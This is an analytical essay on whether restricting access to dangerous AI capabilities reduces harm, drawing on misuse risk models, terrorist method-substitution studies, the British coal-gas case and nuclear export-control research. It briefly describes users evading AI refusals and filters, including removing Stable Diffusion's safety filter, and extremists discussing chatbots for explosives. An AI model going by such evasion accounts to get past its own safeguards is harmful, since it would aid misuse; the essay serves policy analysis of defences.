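# Does restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities change what happens?

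## What does it mean for a restriction to change the outcome?

An access restriction is any measure that limits who can use a capability. Dangerous AI capabilities mostly come with useful ones. A model that writes good software can also help someone write malware, and a model that coaches students through laboratory work can also help someone grow a pathogen. Developers and governments therefore keep some models, or some of their functions, away from most people. The counterfactual impact of a restriction is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

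Whether a restriction keeps people out is a separate question from whether it changes the outcome. A developer may keep every unapproved user away from a model and still change nothing, because the people it turned away found another tool or never meant any harm. A restriction that many people get around may still have a large effect if the few it stops are the dangerous ones. Attackers, rival developers, states and defenders all adjust to a restriction, so a comparison of outcomes with and without it has to include their responses.

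### The kinds of restriction on AI

The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, and a developer's options depend on how it releases them. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces, also called weights). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself.

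There are five main kinds of restriction:

- Withholding a model: the developer does not release it, so outsiders have nothing to query or copy.
- Vetted access: only approved users get the model's most dangerous functions, after the developer has checked who they are.
- Refusals and filters: training makes the model decline harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.
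- Securing weights: the developer guards the parameter files against theft, because a thief could run a copy with no filter and no monitoring.
- Controls on chips: a government limits who can buy the specialised processors that large models need for training and use.

Developers combine these measures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed assistant whose classifiers log suspicious requests. A user who keeps making them loses the account, and identity checks make it hard to open a new one. Most of these safeguards stop working once the model's weights are released. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) recounts that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

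Restrictions also hinder legitimate users, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Filters at the time were so crude that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The alternative is to act after someone has misused a capability, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit. Much of that belongs under resilience, society's ability to block, withstand and recover from attacks whatever tools the attackers have. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of Anderljung and Hazell's argument, favours these later measures where they suffice, since they usually burden legitimate users less. They think restrictions are most justified where the possible harm is severe, where a restriction can be narrow, and where the other measures would do little alone. The last condition affects how much a restriction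 changes the outcome, because one that duplicates a working defence prevents very little harm.

### A formula for expected harm

Suppose that several actors might use some capability to do harm. The expected harm is a sum over them:

H = Σᵢ tᵢ × cᵢ × sᵢ × dᵢ

Here tᵢ is the chance that actor i tries, cᵢ the chance that an actor who tries obtains the capability, sᵢ the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and dᵢ the damage if it does. If an actor has several methods available, each has its own values of c, s and d, and the sum uses the values for the method the actor picks. The counterfactual impact of a restriction is H without it minus H with it.

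Risk analysts use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It estimates each factor for a world without language models and for a world with them, and the difference is the uplift. In its narrower sense, uplift means how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It tentatively estimates that AI raises the risk in seven of them, with no single factor responsible: more people attack, they attack more often, they succeed more often and they do more damage.

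A restriction acts directly on c, the chance of obtaining the capability. Refusals and filters are a slightly different case, because a persistent user can often get past them at a price in time. Clymer and colleagues put that price into their model. With a attempts a year and damage D per success, they write the risk as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where t is now the time that an attacker invests, f(t) describes how that time varies among attackers, and p(t) is the chance of success after that much work. An attacker who needs r answers from the model, and gets through Q of them a day, takes r/Q days if nothing stands in the way. With safeguards the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evading them. Someone who needs six weeks of help and would lose patience after eight succeeds if evasion costs one week and gives up if it costs three. Such a person is a marginal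 actor, one for whom a modest rise in cost or difficulty decides whether to acquire or use a capability. A well-funded and stubborn group is not marginal, and the same three weeks hardly matter to it.

The other factors change because people respond to the restriction. An actor who cannot get the best tool may lose interest, which lowers t, or may choose a worse method, which lowers s. Defenders with more time may lower s and d. Clymer and colleagues leave most of this out. They hold the number of attempts fixed and acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can set those assumptions conservatively. Explanations of proliferation also differ in which factor they stress: supply-side explanations focus on what actors can get (c), and demand-side explanations on what they want (t).

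A large uplift can come with a much smaller change in harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) imagined AI systems that raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also help to plan an attack. In his model, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75%. The second rise is smaller because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which he thinks the desire to carry out such an attack is rarer than among biologists with doctorates, even after he doubles his estimate of it for those groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*,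 forecasters also associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A harmful project has many steps. The bottleneck is the step that decides whether the project succeeds, and easing any other step changes little. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares this to a ladder. The actor already has some rungs, AI adds others, and any still missing keep the actor from the top. Restricting access to the AI changes nothing if the actor could have got the same rungs elsewhere, but it may decide whether the project succeeds if the AI adds the last missing rung.

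Three differences in risk are also easy to confuse. The uplift that Clymer and colleagues calculate is the risk with a safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The impact of the safeguards is the risk with an unsafeguarded assistant minus the risk with a safeguarded one. Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies.

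For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists to estimate the chance that humans cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. At face value, the measures avert 0.85 percentage points of risk, while AI still adds 0.1 points to the original figure. Someone who compares only the first and last estimates will think that the safeguards failed or weren't needed. The 0.85-point reduction can't be credited to access restrictions alone, because the measures also included a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

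### Five possible results

Five things can happen to the harm that a restriction is meant to stop. The harm is prevented if the actor gives up for good, or tries and fails because they lack the capability. It is delayed if the actor gets the capability later through diffusion, which is the spread of a capability to more actors by release, sale, theft, leak or independent development. A delay can still be useful because it creates a preparation window, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in models nobody controls. Defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

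A restriction displaces harm when the blocked actor switches to another method, supplier or target, which is called substitution. Righetti suspects that many would-be bioterrorists would not persist for long because conventional explosives are easier. We would usually expect displaced harm to be smaller than the original harm, because people tend to try the most promising method first. Harm is unchanged if everyone who would have caused it finds an equivalent substitute, or if nobody was going to attack.

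A restriction can also increase harm, because keeping a model from criminals may also keep it from the people who defend hospitals and power grids. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights that defenders can run such models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace, so we can't assume that a restriction there would reduce harm.

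One restriction can have several of these results at once, because actors differ. In an invented example, 20 actors would attack using AI, each with a 10% chance of success, for an expected 2.0 successful attacks. A restriction blocks 15 of them, of whom nine switch to an older method with a 4% chance of success and six give up. The other five find equivalent access.

| What the actors do | Number | Chance of success | Expected attacks |
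|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the older method | 9 | 4% | 0.36 |
| Give up | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Find equivalent access | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| All actors | 20 | | 0.86 |

The restriction reduces expected attacks by 1.14, from 2.0 to 0.86. The six actors who give up account for 0.60 of that reduction and the nine who switch account for 0.54, so nearly half the benefit comes from people who still attack, but less effectively. An analyst who ignored substitution would count all 15 blocked actors at 10% each and get a reduction of 1.5. If all 20 actors find equivalent access, the restriction has no impact, however many requests the developer refused.

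The example assumes that all attacks are equally harmful, and the result depends on that assumption. If a successful attack by the older method did a little over four times the damage of an AI-assisted one, the restriction would leave total harm unchanged. If it did more damage than that, the restriction would increase total harm even though it reduced the number of attacks. The result also depends on what happens during any delay. If the 15 blocked actors simply wait six months for an open-weight model of equal power, all 2.0 expected attacks still happen, most of them late. But if defenders use the six months to halve the attackers' chance of success, the 15 actors account for 0.75 expected attacks instead of 1.5, so the delay does some good.

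### Why the difference is hard to observe

In practice, unlike in the example, we can observe only one of the two worlds. A year without attacks could mean that the restriction prevented them or that nobody was planning any. A developer's logs show which requests its filters blocked, but not which of the users who sent them were serious or what those users did afterwards.

For the gravest harms, even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a restriction worked. Murray and colleagues note that data on harm caused by AI are too scarce to test their models properly. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose. If the specialists' medians above held constant for thirty years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be 89% with the protective measures (0.4% a year) and 69% without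 them (1.25% a year). Three decades without a catastrophe would therefore be only slight evidence that the measures worked, even though on these figures they cut the risk by two thirds.

Records of attempts are also uneven. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. He doubts that the true success rate is that high, because successes are easier to observe than failed or abandoned attempts. Estimating a restriction's impact requires data on those attempts too.

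Developers and governments restrict capabilities they already think are dangerous, often just as those capabilities become more dangerous. A comparison may therefore find more incidents involving restricted models than unrestricted ones, and incidents may rise after a restriction even if it is working. The bias can also run the other way, because the alarm that leads to a restriction also leads defenders to patch their systems, and those patches may account for all of a later fall in attacks.

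Experiments solve only part of this problem. A trial can give a model to a random half of a group of volunteers and measure how many more of them complete a task than the rest, which estimates s for people like them. It cannot randomize access among terrorists or measure how many would have tried. Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The more informative cases are those where access to a weapon changed for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous its likely users seemed, such as theft or the collapse of the state that guarded it.

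## When do an attacker's own choices matter more than access?

An attack requires someone whose means and surroundings allow it and who is ready to carry it out. Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr, political scientists who studied why states go to war, called these conditions opportunity and willingness. In the formula for expected harm, t (the chance that an actor tries) stands for willingness, while c and s (the chances of obtaining the capability and of succeeding with it) stand mostly for opportunity. The factors multiply, so access makes no difference to the harm from someone who will never try.

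Whether aims or access matter more depends on which is scarcer. Almost any adult can get a knife or a car, but very few use one to kill strangers, so the amount of that violence depends almost entirely on willingness. Access matters more when many people want to do something and few can. The argument that aims matter more claims that most people who could misuse a capability don't want to, and that the few who do will find another way. People also make this argument about states that could build nuclear weapons and choose not to. If both claims always held, restricting access would change nothing, so any effect a restriction has comes from cases where they don't hold.

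### Choosing among methods

Suppose an attacker rates each method as

V = πv − k

where π is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, v is how much the attacker values success, and k is the cost in money, time and danger. The attacker picks the method with the highest V, and does nothing if every V is below zero. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of research on the subject, describes defensive measures in similar terms, as attempts to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. An access restriction can do either.

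Here are three invented actors facing a restriction that raises the cost of method A by 3.

| Actor | V of A before | V of A after | V of next-best method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, poor alternative | 10 | 7 | 4 | Keeps using A |
| Committed, good alternative | 10 | 7 | 9 | Switches |
| Ambivalent | 2 | −1 | −2 | Gives up |

The ambivalent actor and the committed actor with a good alternative are both marginal, since the extra difficulty changes what they do. But the committed actor loses only 1 unit out of 10 by switching. A good alternative makes it easier to get actors to switch from method A, but also makes it less useful to do so. The committed actor with a poor alternative would drop method A only if the extra difficulty exceeded 6 units, and would then be much worse off.

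V measures what the attacker gains from an attack, not the damage to everyone else. An attacker may switch to a method that serves their cause less well but kills more people.

Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, set out a fuller model. A terrorist group divides its resources between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda, and chooses the division that maximises its expected utility:

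E(U) = πU(W_S) + (1 − π)U(W_F)

W_S is the group's position if an attack succeeds, and W_F is its position if the attack fails, which may leave it with members in prison and replacements to train. The group must divide its attack budget among methods, and it does best when the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If a government makes one method harder, the group moves money into the others. If the government freezes the group's assets or infiltrates it, the group has less to spend on every method. Enders and Sandler conclude that authorities should steer attackers toward less harmful methods and make all methods harder at once.

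On this reasoning, the breadth of an AI restriction matters. A filter that blocks questions about one kind of weapon makes one method harder. Withholding a general-purpose model is more like taking away resources, because the model can help with target research, coding and forging documents, so an attacker can't make up for losing it by changing methods. But the attacker can still use the next-best model, so the loss is only the difference between the two models.

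### Hijackings after metal detectors

The best-known evidence that attackers switch methods comes from airports, which began to install metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings of American planes afterwards, as the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* recounts, but he studied only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. They added terms for the start of each policy to estimate whether, for example, kidnappings rose when hijacking became harder.

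Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after the detectors arrived, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, rose. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, had already found that other hostage-taking increased as hijackings declined. They found no visible effect from international agreements, as the choice model predicts if the agreements did little to make attacks harder or riskier. In the University of Alabama article, Enders said that one other complex attack replaced each hijacking prevented.

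Fortifying US embassies similarly reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. Enders and Sandler note in their 2001 paper that the earlier attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas the assassins targeted staff who had left the secure grounds. Sandler concluded in an article from the NSF, the US science funding agency, that the number of incidents may have fallen while the harm to people rose.

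The fall in hijackings is better established than the displacement to other attacks. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, found over 20,000 studies of terrorism, only seven of which evaluated a policy with even moderate rigour. They accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that displacement may occur. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of evaluated programmes, gives a combined estimate of about six fewer hijackings per period (three months in most of the studies). These studies compare the years before and after a policy, so other changes around the same time can distort the result. For instance, Israel began a series of military reprisals in September 1972, and Lum and colleagues report that such reprisals increased terrorism in the short run, so part of the rise in other attacks may have been unrelated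 to airport security.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the question with a different database, looking only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They found a mixture of displacement and spill-over benefits, meaning reductions in attacks that the detectors were not meant to stop. So even groups with a record of attacking planes did not always switch to other kinds of attack.

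Some groups kept targeting aviation but changed their technique. In *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures*, Jenkins (2023) writes that terrorist hijackings had almost ceased by 2020 but that sabotage remained a concern. In 2009 a man tried and failed to blow up an airliner with a bomb hidden in his underwear. Al-Qaeda's bomb-maker then designed an improved version to get past airport security (RAND, 2012), and the plot failed only because the man who volunteered to carry the bomb was an intelligence operative.

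### Suicides after a change of gas

In the early 1960s, the gas in British homes was made largely from coal and contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. For commercial reasons, the industry changed how it made gas and later switched to natural gas. This made a means of suicide less available for reasons unrelated to the people at risk, so the case is more informative than most.

Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, compared suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland with the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas. Suicides by gas fell markedly in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. He considered other explanations, including a change in the official classification of deaths, and judged a simple causal explanation likely.

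Kreitman found that suicides by other means had generally increased, markedly so in some groups. This complicates the common claim that this case proves hardly anyone switches method. Some of the increase may be substitution, but some might have happened anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (1984), pointed out that the UK suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience and to later trends in other developed countries. Suicides by means other than gas did follow unemployment, with a correlation of +0.88 from 1955 to 1980 and +0.70 from 1964 to 1974.

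A correlation between two series that both rise over time is weak evidence of cause, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link between suicide and unemployment was complex and probably indirect. But the overall suicide rate fell in years when they would have expected it to rise, so many people who would have used gas probably did not switch to another method. If they were right about unemployment, the change of gas also saved more lives than the fall in the overall rate suggests.

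The most likely reasons for the contrast with hijacking are planning, persistence and the alternatives available. A hijacking takes preparation, and people who can plan an attack can also plan around an obstacle. A terrorist group may pursue the same cause for decades and replace the members it loses. Many suicidal crises pass, however, and a person who survives an attempt may never make another. A group that wants hostages and publicity can get much of both from a kidnapping. For someone in a suicidal crisis, other means may be harder to obtain, more frightening or less often fatal.

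The restrictions differed too, so we can't attribute the whole difference in outcome to the people involved. A metal detector raises the risk of getting caught, but attackers can look for ways past it. The new gas removed the method from every home that received it. Most restrictions on AI are closer to the metal detector, because other models remain available and users can often find ways around a filter.

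### Why terrorist groups leave tools unused

Terrorist groups mostly don't adopt new technologies that make attacks cheaper, even if they switch methods when one becomes costly. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), describe these groups as conservative organisations that prefer reliable and inexpensive methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Few members are scientists or engineers, and a new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Testing one also gives the authorities more chances to notice.

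Groups also want their attacks to have particular effects. Even those that set out to kill many civilians usually have a symbolic or political purpose, and a group as violent as Islamic State has supporters it doesn't want to harm. Byman and Subrahmanian give this as one reason most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Religious doctrine can also slow adoption. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) traces how Islamic State's supporters took up generative AI from about 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters questioned whether they could justify using tools trained on unbelievers' data. Supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos, apparently to respect a prohibition on images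 of living beings. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the statement.

Most of the AI use that Broekaert and Clarke observed was for propaganda images, chants, news bulletins and translation, and they found little evidence that it had brought in larger audiences or more recruits. On the group's main chat server, some users discussed asking chatbots for help with explosives or cyberattacks. In one exchange, people suggested that a chatbot could write code for 3D-printed drones, but they didn't share any code. Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that these ideas had led to attacks. They add that many foiled plots never become public, so the known cases are a minimum.

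Two of the known cases show how hard it is to judge what a refusal would have changed. In April 2025, Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna whose ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Investigators found no imminent plot. He might have lost interest if the chatbot had given him nothing, or he might never have acted anyway. In the case of the November 2025 bombing in Delhi, Indian investigators reportedly allege, according to CSIS, that the main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a rocket-borne device. If so, he had a second source, and blocking the chatbot might only have slowed him down.

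When a group doesn't use a technology, the value of restricting it depends on why. If the group doesn't want the technology, a restriction adds nothing. But if the group avoids it because it is expensive, unreliable or hard to use, that difficulty is what protects us, and the group may change its mind once the technology improves. This happened with drones. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many others dismissed early warnings because they pictured terrorists copying American military drones. Islamic State and other groups adapted small drones instead.

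Broekaert and Clarke also cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that violent groups adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and commercially available. Her argument supports the view that groups seldom use the most advanced tools, but it also implies that access matters more than a theory based on aims alone would suggest. A restriction that keeps a capability rare and hard to use prevents it from becoming the kind of tool these groups adopt. Restrictions can no longer do this for propaganda and translation, because freely downloadable models can do both. Some Islamic State supporters prefer models that run on their own computers, since no company can then report their questions to the police.

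Attackers also need skill. Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Written instructions cannot easily replace their experience. If an AI system could, the number of capable attackers would depend less on a few experts, and access to AI would matter far more than it has so far. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers only modestly more competent, partly because inexperienced people often fail under stress whatever advice they have.

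### The rare determined attacker

All this evidence concerns typical groups, but expected harm may depend mostly on unusual ones. Suppose 1,000 ordinary attackers kill two people each, and one other group has a 1% chance of killing a million. That group accounts for 10,000 expected deaths, five-sixths of the total. A restriction that halved its chance of success would avert 5,000 expected deaths, while a policy that stopped every ordinary attacker would avert 2,000.

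The figures are invented, but Byman and Subrahmanian take the possibility seriously. They worry most about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons, had many scientists and engineers among its members. Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe while only moderately changing the likely ones, and they note that the attacks of September 2001 were themselves an outlier.

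This is a good reply to the argument from habit, because we can infer little about a cult that wants to end the world from what most groups prefer. It is a weaker reply to the argument from persistence, because the actors who could do the most harm are also the least likely to give up when a task becomes harder. In the choice model, their v is so large that no realistic increase in k brings V below zero.

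Determination does not give an attacker a capability they lack, so a restriction can still reduce harm from someone who never stops trying, provided that every substitute is much worse. For the gravest attacks, then, the effect of a restriction depends heavily on the technical question of whether anything else the attacker can get would do the same job.

### A test for a proposed restriction

To judge a restriction, we can ask how many actors are near the margin, how close their best substitute is, and how persistent they are. Suppose that N actors would have used the capability, each causing expected harm h. A share g gives up, a share m moves to a substitute with expected harm h′, and the rest get the capability anyway. Then

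reduction in harm = N × [g × h + m × (h − h′)]

The number of actors near the margin determines how many people fall into g and m. The closer the substitute, the smaller h − h′ tends to be. It can also be negative, as it was if the assassinations that replaced embassy seizures did more harm than the seizures would have. Persistence reduces g over time, because some people who gave up at first come back when a new source appears. If actors differ greatly in how much harm they could do, it is better to calculate the reduction separately for each kind of actor and add the results, because an average would hide the rare group that matters most.

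Islamic State's translators have many adequate models to choose from, so h′ is nearly equal to h and withholding the newest model achieves almost nothing. An isolated teenager asking about explosives is more like the people whom safer gas protected. He may well drop the idea after a refusal, which would make g high, though a determined teenager could still use a car. For a small group intent on mass killing, g is close to zero, so the benefit of restricting access depends entirely on h′.

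A developer can estimate how close a substitute is by giving testers the same task with the restricted model and with the best unrestricted one. It can also partly measure persistence by checking its logs for whether a refused user rephrases the request or opens another account. A developer that relies on its logs alone will probably overestimate g, because some users who stop asking have gone elsewhere.

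## Did nuclear export controls change who built the bomb?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count nine countries that have them. South Africa also built six bombs and later destroyed them, so ten states have made their own. Either most governments could not get what they needed to build a bomb, or most did not want one. A government set on having the bomb is very persistent and has no close substitute for it, so nuclear export controls are a good test of what restrictions can do against determined actors.

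A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

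Far more countries could have built the bomb than did. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty had the industry and expertise to do it in a crash programme. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) lists 18 countries that had a weapons programme between 1945 and 2000, nine of which succeeded. Not all 18 were among the thirty, since Libya tried with very little industry of its own. But many capable states never started, and a lack of access can't explain that. It may explain why half of those that did start had not built a bomb by 2000.

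### Why governments want the bomb

When Sagan wrote, the usual view was that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they can't meet in another way. He called this the security model and added two others. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because it brings them budgets, prestige or votes. In the norms model, a government builds or renounces the bomb as a symbol of the country's modernity and identity.

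India is Sagan's main case for the view that domestic politics drives decisions to build the bomb. China fought a war with India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so under the security model, India should have hurried to build its own. American intelligence thought India could test one by 1967 or 1968, but Sagan found no sign of a crash programme. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed he could produce a bomb in 18 months. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri objected to the cost and agreed only to preparations for a "peaceful" explosion, which Bhabha's successor halted. After the successor died in 1971, the scientists lobbied Indira Gandhi, and she approved the test of May 1974 on the advice of a very small group. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days in advance. Her government was unpopular, and support for her rose by a third in the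 month after the test.

Sagan concedes that this doesn't prove a domestic motive, because Gandhi never explained her decision. But whatever her reasons, India tested about six years after American analysts had thought it could. Politics in New Delhi caused that delay, and export controls didn't contribute to it.

Explanations based on demand are also easy to construct after the fact. Sagan complains that scholars observe a decision to build the bomb and then look for the threat that must have caused it. His own models are open to a similar complaint, since almost any government has some faction that stands to gain from a bomb. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries' decisions and concludes that domestic politics and norms matter, but security concerns shape both.

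Leaders' statements are not much better as evidence. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." It also quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, who said in 1974 that his country would not divert vast resources to a nuclear programme if its needs for conventional arms were met. Both remarks fit the security model. But Bhutto wanted the United States to sell him conventional arms, so he had a reason to say this whether or not it was true.

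### What foreign help does

Statistical studies try to separate supply from demand by comparing many countries over many years. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) distinguished between exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They found that proliferation is associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak integration in the world economy. Economic development mainly reflects what a state can do, while the other three factors mainly reflect what it wants. In *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) distinguished between having a programme and having the weapons. In the 2007 article itself, they reported that security concerns and technical capability both help explain which states start a programme. Members of the Non-Proliferation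 Treaty were less likely to start one, though states that don't want the bomb are also more likely to sign the treaty.

Neither study measured help from other states, which export controls are meant to stop, but Kroenig did. He counted a state as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" if a more advanced state had helped it design or build weapons, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He did not count power reactors or scientific exchanges. He argues that sensitive assistance gives the recipient proven designs, saves it much trial and error and lowers its costs. It also shortens the time other governments have to intervene. For example, France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and by the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had gone, Washington had few ways left to stop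 it.

His sample covers 156 countries and 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year). He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, in which the hazard is the risk that a state acquires the bomb in a given year if it has not done so already:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here t is time, h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, each x is a characteristic of the state, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic is associated with the risk. Kroenig's coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, a state that had received such assistance had about eight times the risk of a similar state that had not. He then repeated the analysis for only the 18 countries with a weapons programme. The table gives the multipliers calculated from his coefficients.

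| Characteristic | All 156 countries | 18 countries with a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Received sensitive assistance | × 8.1 | × 4.4 |
| Above a threshold of industrial capacity | × 31 | × 26 |
| Has at least one enduring rival | × 11 | × 4.6 |
| Has a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | × 0.17 | × 0.44 |

Kroenig concludes that states' ability to get nuclear weapons best explains the differences among countries, and he finds only modest support for explanations from demand. His estimated effects are less one-sided. Having a rival raises the risk at least as much as foreign help does, and a nuclear-armed ally reduces it by five-sixths. But the estimates for these demand factors are less precise. Rivalry and alliance are significant only at the 10% level in the full sample, and not even at that level among states with programmes. With nine acquisitions in 55 years, no estimate can be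 very precise, and even the eightfold figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to about 28. Kroenig also finds no clear link between acquiring the bomb and openness to trade, although Singh and Way's results, using the same measure of openness, had suggested one.

A state's chance of acquiring the bomb can rise eightfold and still be low. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years come to about 0.15% a year. At that rate a state has a 3% chance of acquiring the bomb within twenty years, and at eight times that rate it has a 22% chance. The outcomes for the twelve states on Kroenig's list of recipients are roughly similar. China, Israel and Pakistan had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight, Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria and Libya, do not have the bomb. Six of the nine states that acquired it by 2000 had received no sensitive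 assistance, as Kroenig defines it.

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues more broadly that even apparently innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. It draws on more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. If this is right, controls on enrichment and reprocessing equipment come late, because trained people and civilian experience have already made a weapon seem possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and also helps countries develop civilian ones. Gartzke and Kroenig describe a similar finding by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that receiving this technical help raised the probability of proliferation.

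### Did the help follow the intent?

All these results face the objection that a government that has decided to build the bomb looks for suppliers, so foreign help and nuclear weapons could occur together even if the help made no difference. Fuhrmann's own dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

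Suppliers do not give help at random, so Kroenig matched each observation of a state that had received help with the most similar observation of a state that had not, using wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. With matching, the estimated effect grew to more than a twelvefold increase. But matching can only account for factors that researchers have measured, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb. That may differ greatly even between two countries with the same income and number of rivals.

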